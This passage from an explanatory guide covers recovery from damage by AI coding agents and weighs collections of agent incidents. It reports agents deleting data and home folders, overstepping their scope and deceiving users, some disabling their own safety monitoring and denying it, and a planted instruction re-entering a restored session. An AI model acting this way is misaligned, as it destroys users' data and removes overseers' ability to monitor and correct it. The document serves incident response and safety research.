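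Restarting the agent can also bring the problem back. For about four hours after someone stops a Remote Control server, running the same command in the same folder restores the sessions it was serving. If a planted instruction caused the trouble, it may still be in the conversation, in which case the model will receive it again with the next request. Starting a new session avoids this, provided the developer has also removed the file that contained the instruction.

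### What can be restored

| What the agent damaged | Where a good copy may be | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Code that someone had pushed | GitHub, or a colleague's computer | The agent may have overwritten the branch on GitHub |
| Commits that existed only on the laptop | The laptop's `.git` folder | Lost if the agent damaged that folder too |
| Edits that nobody had committed | A backup, or the editor's own file history | Git usually has no copy |
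| Photographs and other personal files | A backup | Recovery software often fails on modern drives |
| Rows in a database | A backup that the agent's credentials can't delete | Anything added since the last backup |
| Data sent to an outsider | Nowhere | Nobody can reliably get it back |

Developers often lose uncommitted edits because they think of Git as a backup and some Git commands discard such edits. In *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, yurukusa counted three separate reports of such losses between 25 April and 8 May 2026. Before sending the payment request, the developer could take less than a minute to commit the morning's changes to a private branch and push it.

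Recovery software is a less reliable last resort than it used to be, when a deleted file's contents stayed on the disk until something else overwrote them. With most solid-state drives, the operating system sends a command called TRIM that identifies the free blocks, and the drive can then erase them. After the four-minute deletion that The CyberSec Guru describes, recovery tools could list the files' names, but their contents were all zeros.

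A deletion can also remove what the developer needs to repair the damage. Docker describes a clean-up command from Claude that targeted three project folders and the user's whole home folder. It deleted the Keychain, where a Mac stores saved logins, so every app lost its sign-in and Claude Code couldn't contact its own servers. Developers should therefore keep recovery codes and backup passwords somewhere other than the laptop.

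The company should restore the shop's backup into a new, empty database and compare it with the live one. Copying last night's backup straight over the live database would erase today's orders, including any the agent left intact.

### What incident collections can show

Collections of published cases show what kinds of damage to prepare for. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 for the security company Cyera. They sorted the reports with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 cases of damage relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system did harm without an outside attacker. Deletion was the largest group in their breakdown, with 65 cases, most involving coding agents.

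The totals need some caution. The categories add up to 218 cases, not 188, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Some cases have nothing to do with coding, such as robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers. The collection can also repeat errors from its sources. For example, it describes some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, although Railway had restored the database.

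Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to wider use of coding agents. More use would produce more accidents even if each session were as safe as before, so the rise doesn't show that agents became more dangerous. Cyera sells data security and benefits from alarming numbers, but its researchers are probably right that many leaks and permission problems never become public, because companies can fix them quietly.

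Some collections also use AI to write their entries. The summary in OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is labeled "AI generated". Since Halamish and Tokarev drew on OECD data, a mistake in such a summary could pass from one collection to another.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers only cases in which an agent clearly and knowingly went against the user's intention, not honest mistakes. Of its 44 incidents, 18 came from METR's own tests and most of the others from Anthropic's reports on its models. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and tried to deceive someone. But none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, METR can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

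In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Companies also choose which incidents to disclose. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI didn't announce its agents' takeover of a German wiki because it considered the case similar to ones it had already shared.

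Surveys suggest that published cases are a small part of the total. In a survey by the research firm EMA, 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). That could include anything from an unwanted edit to a deleted database. None of these collections includes the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how often a session causes harm.
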